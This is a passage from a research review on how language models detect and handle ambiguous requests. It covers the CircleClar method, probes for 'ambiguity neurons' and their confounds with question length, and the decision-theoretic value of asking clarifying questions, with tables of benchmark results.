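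On AmbigQA, even the strongest model tested knew far fewer answers per question than the dataset lists. Part of that gap must come from wrong or unsupported answers in the dataset, which no model should reproduce.

### Why clarifications match answers one to one

An assistant that wants to ask a useful question needs readings as well as answers. Tang and colleagues connect the two by setting three conditions on a clarification, which here means a rewritten question that settles what the original left open:

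- *Uniqueness.* The clarification has exactly one right answer, as in "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?"
- *Faithfulness.* That answer is also a right answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" fails, because Mowgli's actor didn't voice the snake.
- *Answer equivalence.* Clarifications with the same answer count as one. Calling the snake by its name, Kaa, doesn't create a new reading.

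Clarifications can be grouped by answer. Uniqueness and faithfulness ensure that each group corresponds to one answer in $\mathcal{W}$, and answer equivalence ensures that no two groups share an answer. Tang and colleagues also assume that every answer has at least one valid clarification, so every answer has a group. Groups and answers therefore match one-to-one, and counting answers gives the same number as counting distinct clarifications.

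The proof is short because most of it follows directly from the conditions, which depend only on the answer. "Who played the title role in the 2014 film *Lucy*?" has the single answer Scarlett Johansson, so it technically counts as a clarification of the question about the snake. Tang and colleagues accept that a valid clarification could have an unrelated meaning, but say this doesn't happen in practice because the model writes each one from the original question and the answer. The conditions also treat readings that share an answer as one. If one actor had voiced the snake in both films, the question would count as unambiguous, which seems right, since an assistant could answer it without asking which film the user meant.

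### CircleClar

If answers and clarifications match, a model that knows an answer should be able to go from the answer to a clarification and back again. Tang and colleagues turn this into a procedure called *CircleClar*, which needs only the model's text outputs. For factual questions it works as follows:

1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question, six times over. GPT-5.4 mini merges answers that mean the same thing.
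2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that has this answer and no other. The prompt tells it not to put the answer in the question.
3. The model answers each clarified question ten times, without seeing the original answer.
4. CircleClar keeps an answer if it is the most common of the ten replies and makes up at least six of them.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a model knows the 2016 cast but has mixed up the 1967 one, and believes that George Sanders, who voiced the tiger, voiced the snake. Its six lists contain four names between them:

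| Listed answer | Clarified question | Ten new answers | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlett Johansson | Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film? | Johansson 10 | Yes |
| Bill Murray | Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film? | Johansson 10 | No |
| George Sanders | Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film? | Sanders 8, Holloway 2 | Yes |
| Sterling Holloway | Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film? | Sanders 8, Holloway 2 | No |

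Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in 2016, was a stray guess and disappears once the question is specific. The wrong answer George Sanders remains because the model gives it consistently, and the right answer is lost. CircleClar reports two answers, so the assistant asks which film the user means. If the user chooses the 1967 film, the assistant confidently names the wrong actor. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors are hard to distinguish from knowledge when only the outputs are available. CircleClar also can't recover a reading that is missing from all six lists.

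The example takes 50 calls to the model (six lists, four clarifications and 40 answers), plus further calls to compare the answers.

### How many known answers it finds

Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with three other methods. One prompted the model for a single list of answers, and another sampled 50 single answers. The third was adapted from input clarification ensembling, which writes clarifications and then answers them. The adapted version kept every answer above a probability threshold. The test set contained 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, the 100 questions in the repaired set AmbigQA-HQ, and 96 from the text-to-SQL benchmark Ambrosia.

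*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) is a benchmark designed so that each question stays ambiguous even to someone who can see the whole database. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can be a request for every gym's own classes or only for the classes that all the gyms share. The prompt includes the database, so a model may fail because it misses a reading or can't write the query, but not because it lacks facts.

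The table gives the average F1 against the answers each model knew, in percent:

| Method | AmbigQA-HQ: GPT-5.4 mini | AmbigQA-HQ: GPT-5.5 | AmbigQA: GPT-5.4 mini | AmbigQA: GPT-5.5 | Ambrosia: GPT-5.4 mini | Ambrosia: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 59.4 | 68.5 | 38.3 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| Fifty samples | 55.5 | 61.8 | 39.6 | 44.8 | 36.1 | 45.5 |
| Clarifications first | 63.9 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
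| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 56.4 | 48.6 |

The tests also included two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B. CircleClar had the highest F1 in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. Five of those seven were with the Qwen models, and none were with GPT-5.5.

The comparison slightly favors CircleClar in one respect, because an answer entered the reference set if the model returned to it when given a human-written clarification, which is almost the same as CircleClar's own test. It slightly favors the clarifications-first method in another, because Tang and colleagues tuned that method's threshold to get the best F1 for each model and question set, while CircleClar used the same threshold throughout.

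CircleClar's check mainly removes wrong answers, so it helps models that produce many of them. On 100 clear questions, where any extra answer is an error, the check raised Qwen3-4B's F1 from 48.7 with a single list to 68.7. GPT-5.5 scored about 87 with or without the check, and its weakness was leaving answers out. On AmbigQA-HQ, its single list contained 69% of the answers it knew on average, while the clarifications-first method found 85%. Xu and colleagues' text-to-SQL models likewise returned more readings when they listed interpretations before answering.

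### One list against fifty samples

A list of answers is a verbalized estimate, and fifty separate answers are the raw material of a sampled one. Both methods had the same target here, so we can compare them directly. These are the F1 scores on AmbigQA-HQ:

| Model | One list | Fifty samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.4 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5 | 61.8 |

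For GPT-5.5, a single call asking for a list found more of the answers the model knew than fifty separate samples, which found only 58%. The samples were slightly more precise (84%, against 79% for the list). Drawing more samples mostly repeats the dominant reading, whereas each item in a list is generated with the earlier ones in view, which makes a different reading more likely. Saparina and Lapata make the same argument for generating readings one after another, and confirmed the effect by comparing this method with separate sampling.

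Weaker models lose more precision when they produce the extra variety. Qwen3-30B's list included 80% of the answers it knew, compared with 69% for the samples, but its precision was only 40%, compared with 54% for the samples. The prompts may also have contributed to the reversal, because only the sampling prompt allowed a model to reply that it didn't know. When a model knew none of the answers to a question, as was probably common for Qwen3-4B, only an empty set counted as correct.

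On Ambrosia, where the database supplies the facts, the list scored higher even for Qwen3-4B, 38.7 to 34.4. This fits the idea that small models do worse on factual questions more because of gaps in knowledge than because of difficulty with listing.

### Earlier detectors against the new labels

The number of answers that CircleClar keeps can also serve as an ambiguity score. Tang and colleagues labeled a question ambiguous for a model if the model knew at least two of the question's answers, and tested how well various detectors predicted this label. CircleClar did best overall, with its clearest lead on AmbigQA-HQ. Most of the other detectors were close to chance, including the disagreement term from input clarification ensembling, the entropy of simulated users' intentions, and the spread of a model's clarifications.

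Tang and colleagues conclude that success at detecting world ambiguity doesn't carry over to model ambiguity. Both question sets contain only questions that are ambiguous in the world, so a perfect detector of world ambiguity would give them all the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, a detector must measure how much the model knows, which most of these methods weren't designed to do. The result is a good reason not to use them for that purpose, but it provides little evidence about how well they detect world ambiguity.

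CircleClar also led in most settings when the task was to choose between answering, clarifying and abstaining. Belief-augmented generation mostly scored near one third, which a system would get by always making the same choice, and explaining the rule in a prompt brought little consistent improvement. The rule itself determined the correct choices in this test, so the scores measure how well each method follows the rule, not whether following it serves users.

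### Perceived ambiguity

In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduce the idea that ambiguity depends on the model, which they call *perceived ambiguity*. Their example is a question about a "national championship". A model that knows of national championships in both tennis and golf can recognise the ambiguity, while a model that knows of only one is likely to treat the question as clear.

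They used the idea to select training data. They took questions that a model had handled wrongly and had the model add whatever details it could to make each one specific. They then computed

$$\text{information gain} = \bar{H}(\text{original question}) - \bar{H}(\text{detailed question})$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions for each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the question. A large gain suggests that the model knew a relevant detail that the question had left out. Kim and colleagues treated these questions as ambiguous whatever the human labels said, and trained the model to request clarification on them. They mixed in an equal number of questions that it already handled correctly.

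Llama 2 7B had an F1 of 76% for ambiguous questions in AmbigTriviaQA when trained on 3,088 examples chosen this way, compared with 71% when trained on all 10,036 AmbigQA training questions with their human labels. F1 was 74% when Kim and colleagues picked the questions with the largest gains from only those that humans had labeled ambiguous. So labels fitted to the model worked somewhat better than human ones. The advantage over the full human-labeled set was similar for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B.

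Whether information gain measures ambiguity is less clear. It is calculated from the text of the question, and a longer, more detailed question may just be more predictable word by word. Lee and colleagues also got an F1 of only 26% with the same method, base model and test set, though they may have trained the model on different questions.

### Which definition to use

Ambiguity should be defined relative to a model, the argument goes, because a model can act only on readings it can use. Baan and colleagues' results support this. Clear rewrites of ambiguous questions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash far more than Qwen3 8B, which mostly lacked the facts needed to answer them. Labels based only on whether a question is ambiguous in the world can't distinguish these cases. An assistant built on Qwen3 8B that relied on such labels would ask many clarifying questions whose answers it couldn't use.

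Lee and colleagues object that such definitions make the label depend on one model's abilities, so it changes with the choice of model and with every update. They define ambiguity by conflict between valid answers, which makes the question about the snake ambiguous for everyone. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, an update that taught a model the 1967 cast would make a clear question ambiguous, even though the question and the user were the same, and researchers would need to relabel their benchmarks for every release.

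A more serious problem is that ignorance can make a model look better. A model that knows only the 2016 cast is scored as correct when it answers "Scarlett Johansson" without mentioning the other film, but a user who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer and no hint that the request was ambiguous. The readings a request has are therefore the better standard for judging how well an assistant serves people. The readings the model knows are more useful for working out why it failed and whether a clarifying question would have helped.

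World ambiguity also depends on knowledge. *AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) describes ambiguity as depending on both the question and the available evidence. The question of when the first Harry Potter film came out looks clear until someone reads that it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In practice, the "world" set is what a few careful people found, and when two annotators searched Wikipedia for answers to the same question, their lists agreed with an F1 of only 60.8% before other workers reviewed them.

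The set of model-known readings also depends on the model's tools. In Su and Cardie's tests, retrieved Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%. A model with a search engine may therefore have more model-known readings than the same model without one.

The hardest case for the model-relative definition is a reading that a model recognises but can't answer. Suppose a model knows that there are two *Jungle Book* films but knows only the 2016 cast. $\mathcal{M}$ contains one answer, so under the rule the model should give it. A better response would name Johansson for the 2016 film and say that the model doesn't know the 1967 cast. If the model knows neither cast, it should abstain under the rule, even though one question to the user and one search would be enough to find the answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their set leaves out such readings,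 and suggest that future work separate recognition from the ability to answer.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, reach the opposite verdict on missing knowledge. They count a request as ambiguous if it mentions something unfamiliar to the model. Asked to "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast", a model that knows only the Google Chromecast and the Samsung Chromebook should ask what the user means. That would help a user who had mixed up the two products. But if Samsung had launched a Chromecast after the model's training ended, the user would have nothing to clarify, and the model should look it up. (For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used invented entities that no model could know, so those labels don't actually vary from model to model.)

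An assistant can score ambiguity and instability separately instead of combining them under one label. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, do this for questions about medical records, such as "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", which could refer to age at diagnosis or age now. Their system writes several interpretations of a question and answers each one several times. An ambiguity score measures how much the interpretations differ, and an instability score measures how much the answers vary for a given interpretation. High ambiguity leads to a clarifying question, and high instability leads to a review of the answer. A request that scores high on both gets both.

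Another test of the instability score used 300 AmbigQA questions with human-written interpretations and five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the questions whose answers varied most overall, accuracy was 57% where instability was low and 21% where it was high. In the medical setting, 25% of requests scored high on both measures, and these accounted for 51% of the errors. A model that always answers "George Sanders" would still get a low instability score, even though the question has other readings.

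## Signs of ambiguity in a model's activations

Researchers can study the text a model writes, such as lists of possible interpretations or sampled answers. With open-weight models, they can also examine *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. If activations differ between ambiguous and clear requests, a detector could flag an ambiguity before the model writes anything.

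### What a linear probe measures

A language model splits a request into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. After each layer, it represents every token by a list of several thousand numbers, called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$P(\text{ambiguous}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i + b\Big)$$

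Here $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the probe's weights on some labeled requests and test the probe on others, without changing the language model.

A high probe score shows that the hidden states for ambiguous and clear requests differ in a way that a weighted sum can detect, but not what the difference is. If the ambiguous requests are shorter than the clear ones, a probe can score well by measuring length. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it responds.

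### Ambiguity neurons

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, three small and now old models. The ambiguous questions came from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, whose questions depend on a time or place. The clear questions were rewrites that supplied the missing detail. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?"

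For each question, they averaged the hidden states at layer 14 over all the tokens to get a single list of numbers. They trained each probe on 800 questions and tested it on 2,000, half of them ambiguous.

To find out which numbers mattered, they ranked the positions in the list by the size of the probe's weights. They then added random noise to the top-ranked positions, varying how many they disturbed, and chose the number that hurt accuracy most. This gave one position for Mistral, one for Gemma and three for Llama. Zhang and colleagues call them "ambiguity-encoding neurons". Finally, they trained new probes that could see only those positions. The table gives each probe's accuracy in percent:

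| Model | Neurons | AmbigQA: all positions | AmbigQA: neurons only | SituatedQA: all positions | SituatedQA: neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 96.9 |

The same models were 47 to 60% accurate when prompted to judge the questions, and the information gain method of Kim and colleagues was 54 to 62% accurate. The selection procedure found the same neurons on both datasets, and probes that used only those neurons still worked well when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

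The two kinds of question differ in length and wording as well as ambiguity. A rewrite that adds a detail is nearly always longer than the original, and often contains an extra name, date or place. None of the methods in the comparison used length or wording alone, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy those features could explain.

Averaging over tokens makes length an especially likely explanation. In many language models, a few positions in the hidden state have enormous, nearly constant values at the first token and small values elsewhere. These are called *massive activations*. Suppose a position has a value of 300 at the first token and about zero at the rest. Its average is 30 for a question of ten tokens and 20 for one of fifteen, so the average indicates the question's length. The neurons found in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B appear to be such positions.

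That would explain why so few positions were enough, why the same ones turned up in both datasets, and why accuracy levelled off before layer 5, with Gemma's single neuron passing 90% by layer 2. Recognising that a question about *The Jungle Book* is ambiguous requires the knowledge that there are two films, which a model's first two layers seem unlikely to supply.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their neuron probes on 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA, most of them clear, and the probes labeled 89 to 99% of them clear. Quiz questions tend to be long and detailed, so a classifier that used only length would probably label most of them clear too.

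### Steering the neurons

A probe only reads hidden states, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect behavior by changing their activations while the model was running, a technique called *activation steering*. They computed the main direction in which hidden states differed between 100 clear questions and 100 ambiguous questions on which a model had refused to answer or asked for clarification. They then added this direction to the hidden states for 500 other ambiguous questions that the model had originally answered directly. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model now abstained, counting both refusals and requests for clarification.

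With only the selected neurons changed, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 52% of the AmbigQA questions, Mistral 7B on 18% and Gemma 7B on 13%. Changing every position raised these figures to 63%, 69% and 54%. Steering the neurons in the opposite direction made the models answer 17% to 56% of the questions they had previously abstained on.

So the hidden states do influence whether these models answer. The evidence of a link to ambiguity is weaker, because the direction comes partly from the difference between abstaining and answering, so adding it might make a model refuse any question. One published example looks like a general refusal. When asked who the current prime minister of Iraq was, the steered Gemma 7B said that it had no access to real-time information, which no clarification from the user could fix. Zhang and colleagues could have checked whether the steered models still answered clear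 questions, but they instead measured how often the probe would mistake a clear question for an ambiguous one and trigger the steering.

### Medical questions and company reports

Probes have scored even higher on medical questions. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make clear medical questions ambiguous by removing clinical details, using vaguer words or adding mild contradictions. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two medical models of similar size. The probes' AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00 on new questions from the two datasets used for training, and 0.89 to 1.00 on a third dataset. On the same tests, semantic entropy scored 0.45 to 0.62 and asking the model scored 0.44 to 0.83. Getting an answer with a probe score took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy.

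Scores this close to perfect are suspicious because people often disagree about what is ambiguous. GPT-4o wrote every ambiguous question and none of the clear ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting GPT-4o's style or the absence of clinical detail. Removing details to make a question ambiguous also changes its length and vocabulary, although Liu and colleagues say that the questions in each pair differ only in how ambiguous they are. They produced all three datasets in the same way, so testing on the third wouldn't reveal whether a probe relied on these cues.

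The signal also appeared in different layers in the two studies. In Llama 3.1 8B, the medical probes did best at layers 28 to 32, whereas the accuracy of the neuron probes levelled off before layer 5. One study used activations from the last token and the other averaged them over all tokens, but the probes may also have detected different things.

Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *FinInteract*, are more cautious about what their probes show. *FinInteract* is a benchmark of 173 ambiguous questions about company reports. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" could refer to the whole company ($46.75 billion) or to its Family of Apps segment ($62.87 billion). The researchers probed four open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

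In the first of two tests, Wang and colleagues compared the last token's hidden state for each question alone with its hidden state when the question came with context that made the meaning clear. They took the average difference as a direction and measured how far apart the two versions were along it at each layer. The separation was close to zero through most of the network and peaked in the last few layers, at about 95 to 98% of the depth. Any added text would change the hidden state somewhat, and they acknowledge that the direction may partly reflect the length, wording or mere presence of the added context.

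The second test avoids that comparison. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the two larger models to tell apart two types of ambiguity: which part of a company a question refers to, and which accounting measure. The probes were right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common type. But every question in this test was ambiguous, so it can't show that a model distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. The probes may also have used the question's topic, since some words tend to go with one type. They say that a proper test would need neutral added context, a baseline that uses only the words, companies left out of the probe's training data, and steering.

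They interpret two more results as signs that models represent a type of ambiguity without acting on it. Probes were best at identifying ambiguity about when a company counts revenue as earned (an AUROC of 0.93, compared with about 0.77 for the two common types), yet no model ever asked about it. Probes also did no better as model size rose from 4B to 32B, even though the larger models' clarifying questions addressed the right type of ambiguity far more often. Both results would also make sense if the probes were recognising topics rather than ambiguity, since even a small model can represent topics well.

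### Controls for length, names and style

Research on other questions has used better controls. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model knows an answer, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B. Question length alone scored at most 0.58, and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60. Probes trained on shuffled labels, or on the input before the first layer had processed it, performed at chance. When the researchers matched the questions for length, the score for Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.89 to 0.83, so most of the signal remained. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the capabilities a query requires, adds a useful check by testing on queries with misleading wording.

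One control would be to add a detail that doesn't resolve the ambiguity. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the film based on Kipling's stories?" is longer than the original question and contains another name, but it still fits both films. If a probe now classifies the question as clear, it is measuring something other than ambiguity. The same people should write both the ambiguous and the clear questions, to rule out differences in style.

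A stricter test would use the same words in both classes and change only how they combine. The example of the two Sams can be adapted for this:

| Request | Contacts: Sam Lee, Sam Shah, Priya Rao | Contacts: Sam Lee, Priya Shah, Priya Rao |
|---|---|---|
| "Send the report to Sam" | Ambiguous | Clear |
| "Send the report to Priya" | Clear | Ambiguous |

Each request and each contact list appears in one ambiguous case and one clear case, so neither a weighted count of words nor a cutoff on length can separate the two classes. A linear probe that separated them, including with names it hadn't seen in training, would have to rely on something the model had computed by comparing the request with the list.

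### Whether activations reveal more than outputs

Wang and colleagues connect their probes to the gap that Su and Cardie found between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it. But even a well-controlled probe might only find information that is already available in the model's outputs, so a successful probe does not by itself show that the model has more information about ambiguity than its outputs reveal.

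Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how this can happen in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time and was right exactly half the time, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.96. Much of this information was missing from the model's answers but present in the scores it gives to possible next words. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89. "Yes" always scored higher, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger gap to count an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without any access to hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the score gap was only 0.008.

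Other work on errors also finds that much of what probes detect is available from the model's output or the prompt. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed 60% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a detector that used output information raised its AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than features of the prompt, a difference within the noise.

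*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports contrary evidence. When comparing numbers written in different notations, Llama 2 7B answered correctly 51% of the time, while a probe trained on its activations was right 98% of the time. A badly placed threshold might explain part of the gap, though, because these figures compare a trained probe with the model's final answers.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for hidden states, using them to choose among answers to multiple-choice questions. In five models with 1B to 8B parameters, this method was more accurate than choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, by up to 32 percentage points on factual tests and by 38 to 52 on TruthfulQA. However, the method learned from fifty labeled examples and the comparison used none, so some of the gap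 may come from the labels.

That paper tests whether hidden states can be used to identify a correct answer, not whether they show that a question has several readings. A model may be able to name the capitals of both the country and the US state, yet fail to detect that "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that the two signals differ. Training probes on AmbigQA's ambiguity labels improved their estimates of the model's uncertainty in only 8 settings, whereas training them on models with artificially induced ignorance did so in 11 of 12.

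Moving the threshold on the probability of "yes" is unlikely to be enough to detect ambiguity, because that probability was hardly informative in the tests by Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The models either had little information about ambiguity or had information that their yes-or-no answers didn't reflect. A probe could help decide between these explanations if researchers tested it on the same questions as the "yes" probability and controlled for length and wording. None of the probe tests on AmbigQA, medical questions and company reports had those controls.

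## When a clarifying question is worth asking

Whether a clarifying question is worth asking depends on the *value of asking*, which is the expected improvement in the final result from hearing the user's answer, before subtracting the time and effort the question takes. An assistant couldn't determine this from ambiguity labels alone, even if a detector using activations or sampled answers labeled every request correctly. Some ambiguities barely affect the result, and others have one reading that nearly everybody means.

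### Putting a number on a question

In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to value learning something before making a choice. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz later applied similar reasoning to software that assists people. One of his principles is to use dialogue to "resolve key uncertainties" while keeping its downsides in mind. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adopts this principle for language models.

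Dong and colleagues write the calculation out for a language model. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability of reading $\theta$, and $U(a,\theta)$ the reward for taking action $a$ when the user meant $\theta$. If the user may give any of several replies $y$ to a question $q$, then

$$\text{Value}(q) = \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid q)\,\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid q, y)\,U(a,\theta)}_{\text{expected reward after the reply}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)}_{\text{expected reward of acting now}}$$

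The assistant should ask only if this value exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose a user who knows two people named Sam says "Send the report to Sam", and means the Sam who is a colleague with probability 0.7 and the final version of the report with probability 0.9. The reward is 1 if the assistant gets both the recipient and the version right, and 0 otherwise. Without asking, the assistant's best choice is to send the final version to the colleague, which gives an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Asking which Sam the user means raises this to 0.90, because the assistant then has to guess only the version. Asking which version raises it only to 0.70. If each question reduces the reward by 0.1, only the question about Sam is worth asking.

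The table repeats the calculation with two other sets of rewards. The readings and their probabilities stay the same throughout.

| Reward | Question | Doubt removed | Acting now | After the reply | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are right | Which Sam? | 0.88 bits | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 1 if both are right | Which version? | 0.47 bits | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Same, but a wrong recipient costs 10 | Which Sam? | 0.88 bits | −2.37 | 0.90 | 3.27 |
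| Same, but a wrong recipient costs 10 | Which version? | 0.47 bits | −2.37 | −2.30 | 0.07 |
| 1 if the recipient is right | Which Sam? | 0.88 bits | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 if the recipient is right | Which version? | 0.47 bits | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

In the middle pair of rows, the report is confidential and the assistant has to send it to somebody. Guessing the colleague now has an expected reward of 0.63 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.37, so the question about Sam is worth twelve times as much as before. (If the assistant could leave the report unsent for a reward of 0, that would be better than guessing, and the question would be worth 0.90.) The request is just as ambiguous as before, so no measure of ambiguity could reflect the change in the question's value.

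In the last pair, the user doesn't mind which version goes out. Asking about it still removes 0.47 bits of doubt, but the question is worth nothing because the reply can't change whether the assistant succeeds. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking about the user's arrival deadline might settle the choice.

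Entropy is a good guide only under special conditions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value formula becomes expected *information gain*, the average fall in entropy, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to the true reading. That reward would suit an assistant that only had to report what the user probably meant, but most users want the assistant to do something.

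### Intent-Sim and a limited budget of questions

To test whether an ambiguity estimate predicts the benefit of asking, researchers need results for the same requests with and without clarification. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, collected such results for question answering, translation and inference between sentences. They wanted estimates that identify the requests a model gets wrong without clarification but right with it. Baan and colleagues add two conditions, that the user can answer the question and that the model couldn't have found the missing detail some other way.

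Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3.5 all the annotated readings of a request and had it write a question that distinguished them, along with the reply for each reading. Their test therefore did not measure the quality of the questions. They then gave these exchanges to GPT-3 and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, all of which are now very old.

They also tried two assumptions about what users want. The first was that every annotated reading of an AmbigQA question is equally likely. The second was that the user wanted the answer annotators gave before anyone looked for ambiguity, which is probably closer to the obvious reading. Clarifying every question raised GPT-3's accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8% under the first assumption and from 51.8% to 61.8% under the second. Treating all readings as equally likely therefore nearly doubled the apparent benefit of clarification, from 10 points to 18. The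 difference was smaller for the Llama models, which gained 14 to 16 points under the first assumption and about 11 under the second. Even with perfect clarification, GPT-3 got nearly four in ten questions wrong under the second, more realistic assumption.

To compute *Intent-Sim*, the model writes one clarifying question, then answers it ten times as if it were the user. The score is the semantic entropy of these replies. In the published example, "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, an entropy of 0.72 bits. Unlike the entropy of ordinary answers, this score shouldn't rise just because the model lacks information about how many awards she won.

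Each method could then clarify only the 10%, 20% or 30% of requests it scored highest. The next table shows the share of the possible gain that each method captured, where clarifying every request counts as 100%. The figures are averages over the six combinations of model and task that Zhang and Choi report. *Self-Ask* asks the model whether it needs a follow-up question.

| Method | 10% of requests | 20% | 30% |
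|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Low probability of the model's answer | 7.0% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Self-Ask | 6.7% | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 12.7% | 21.2% | 31.5% |
| Intent-Sim | 14.2% | 22.2% | 30.5% |

These results are disappointing. When Intent-Sim asked about 10% of requests, it captured four percentage points more of the gain than random choice, and at 30% its advantage almost disappeared. It did best with GPT-3 on AmbigQA, where it captured 49% of the gain by clarifying 30% of the questions, but using the entropy of sampled answers worked exactly as well. In the abstract of the first version, Zhang and Choi (2023) wrote that their system doubled the gain of random choice at the 10% budget. In the published results it did so in one of the six combinations, and the claim is no longer in the abstract. Intent-Sim had the highest AUROC for predicting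 which requests would benefit from clarification in four of the six combinations, but its AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across all six.

Part of the trouble may be that Intent-Sim checks only whether the user's meaning is unclear, not whether the model would guess it correctly anyway or could answer once it knew.

### Simulating the conversation before having it

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues try to calculate the value itself. Their system, *REVOIR*, which they released in September 2026, goes through these steps before every reply:

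1. A language model proposes up to five possible intents and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. The model drafts an answer to the request and scores it against each possible intent. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. It proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it plays a user with each of the intents in turn and writes that user's reply.
4. After each imagined reply, it updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average over the replies, less any cost, is the value of asking.
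5. REVOIR asks the best question if that beats answering now, and otherwise answers.

The penalty depends on how many words the user is willing to read and write per message. Only messages that exceed these limits are penalized, so a short question adds no penalty, however many came before it. This is a strange way to represent a user's patience, although tighter limits did lead to fewer questions in practice.

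The main test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions drawn from AmbigQA, each with several conditions for what a user might have meant. GPT-4o mini played the user and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version, the conversation ended after the first answer, while in the other, a dissatisfied user could correct the assistant, which then tried again.

The main methods compared with REVOIR track intents the same way it does. One asks questions until the entropy of the weights falls below a tuned threshold, and another chooses questions by information gain instead of value. *ReAct*, a common way of prompting agents, just has the model reason briefly and then decide whether to ask. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with word limits chosen so that every method asks roughly four questions in the first version.

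| Method | Questions (answer is final) | Score | Questions (user can correct) | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 3.81 | 0.531 | 4.08 | 1.24 | 0.565 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.562 |
| Model given the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

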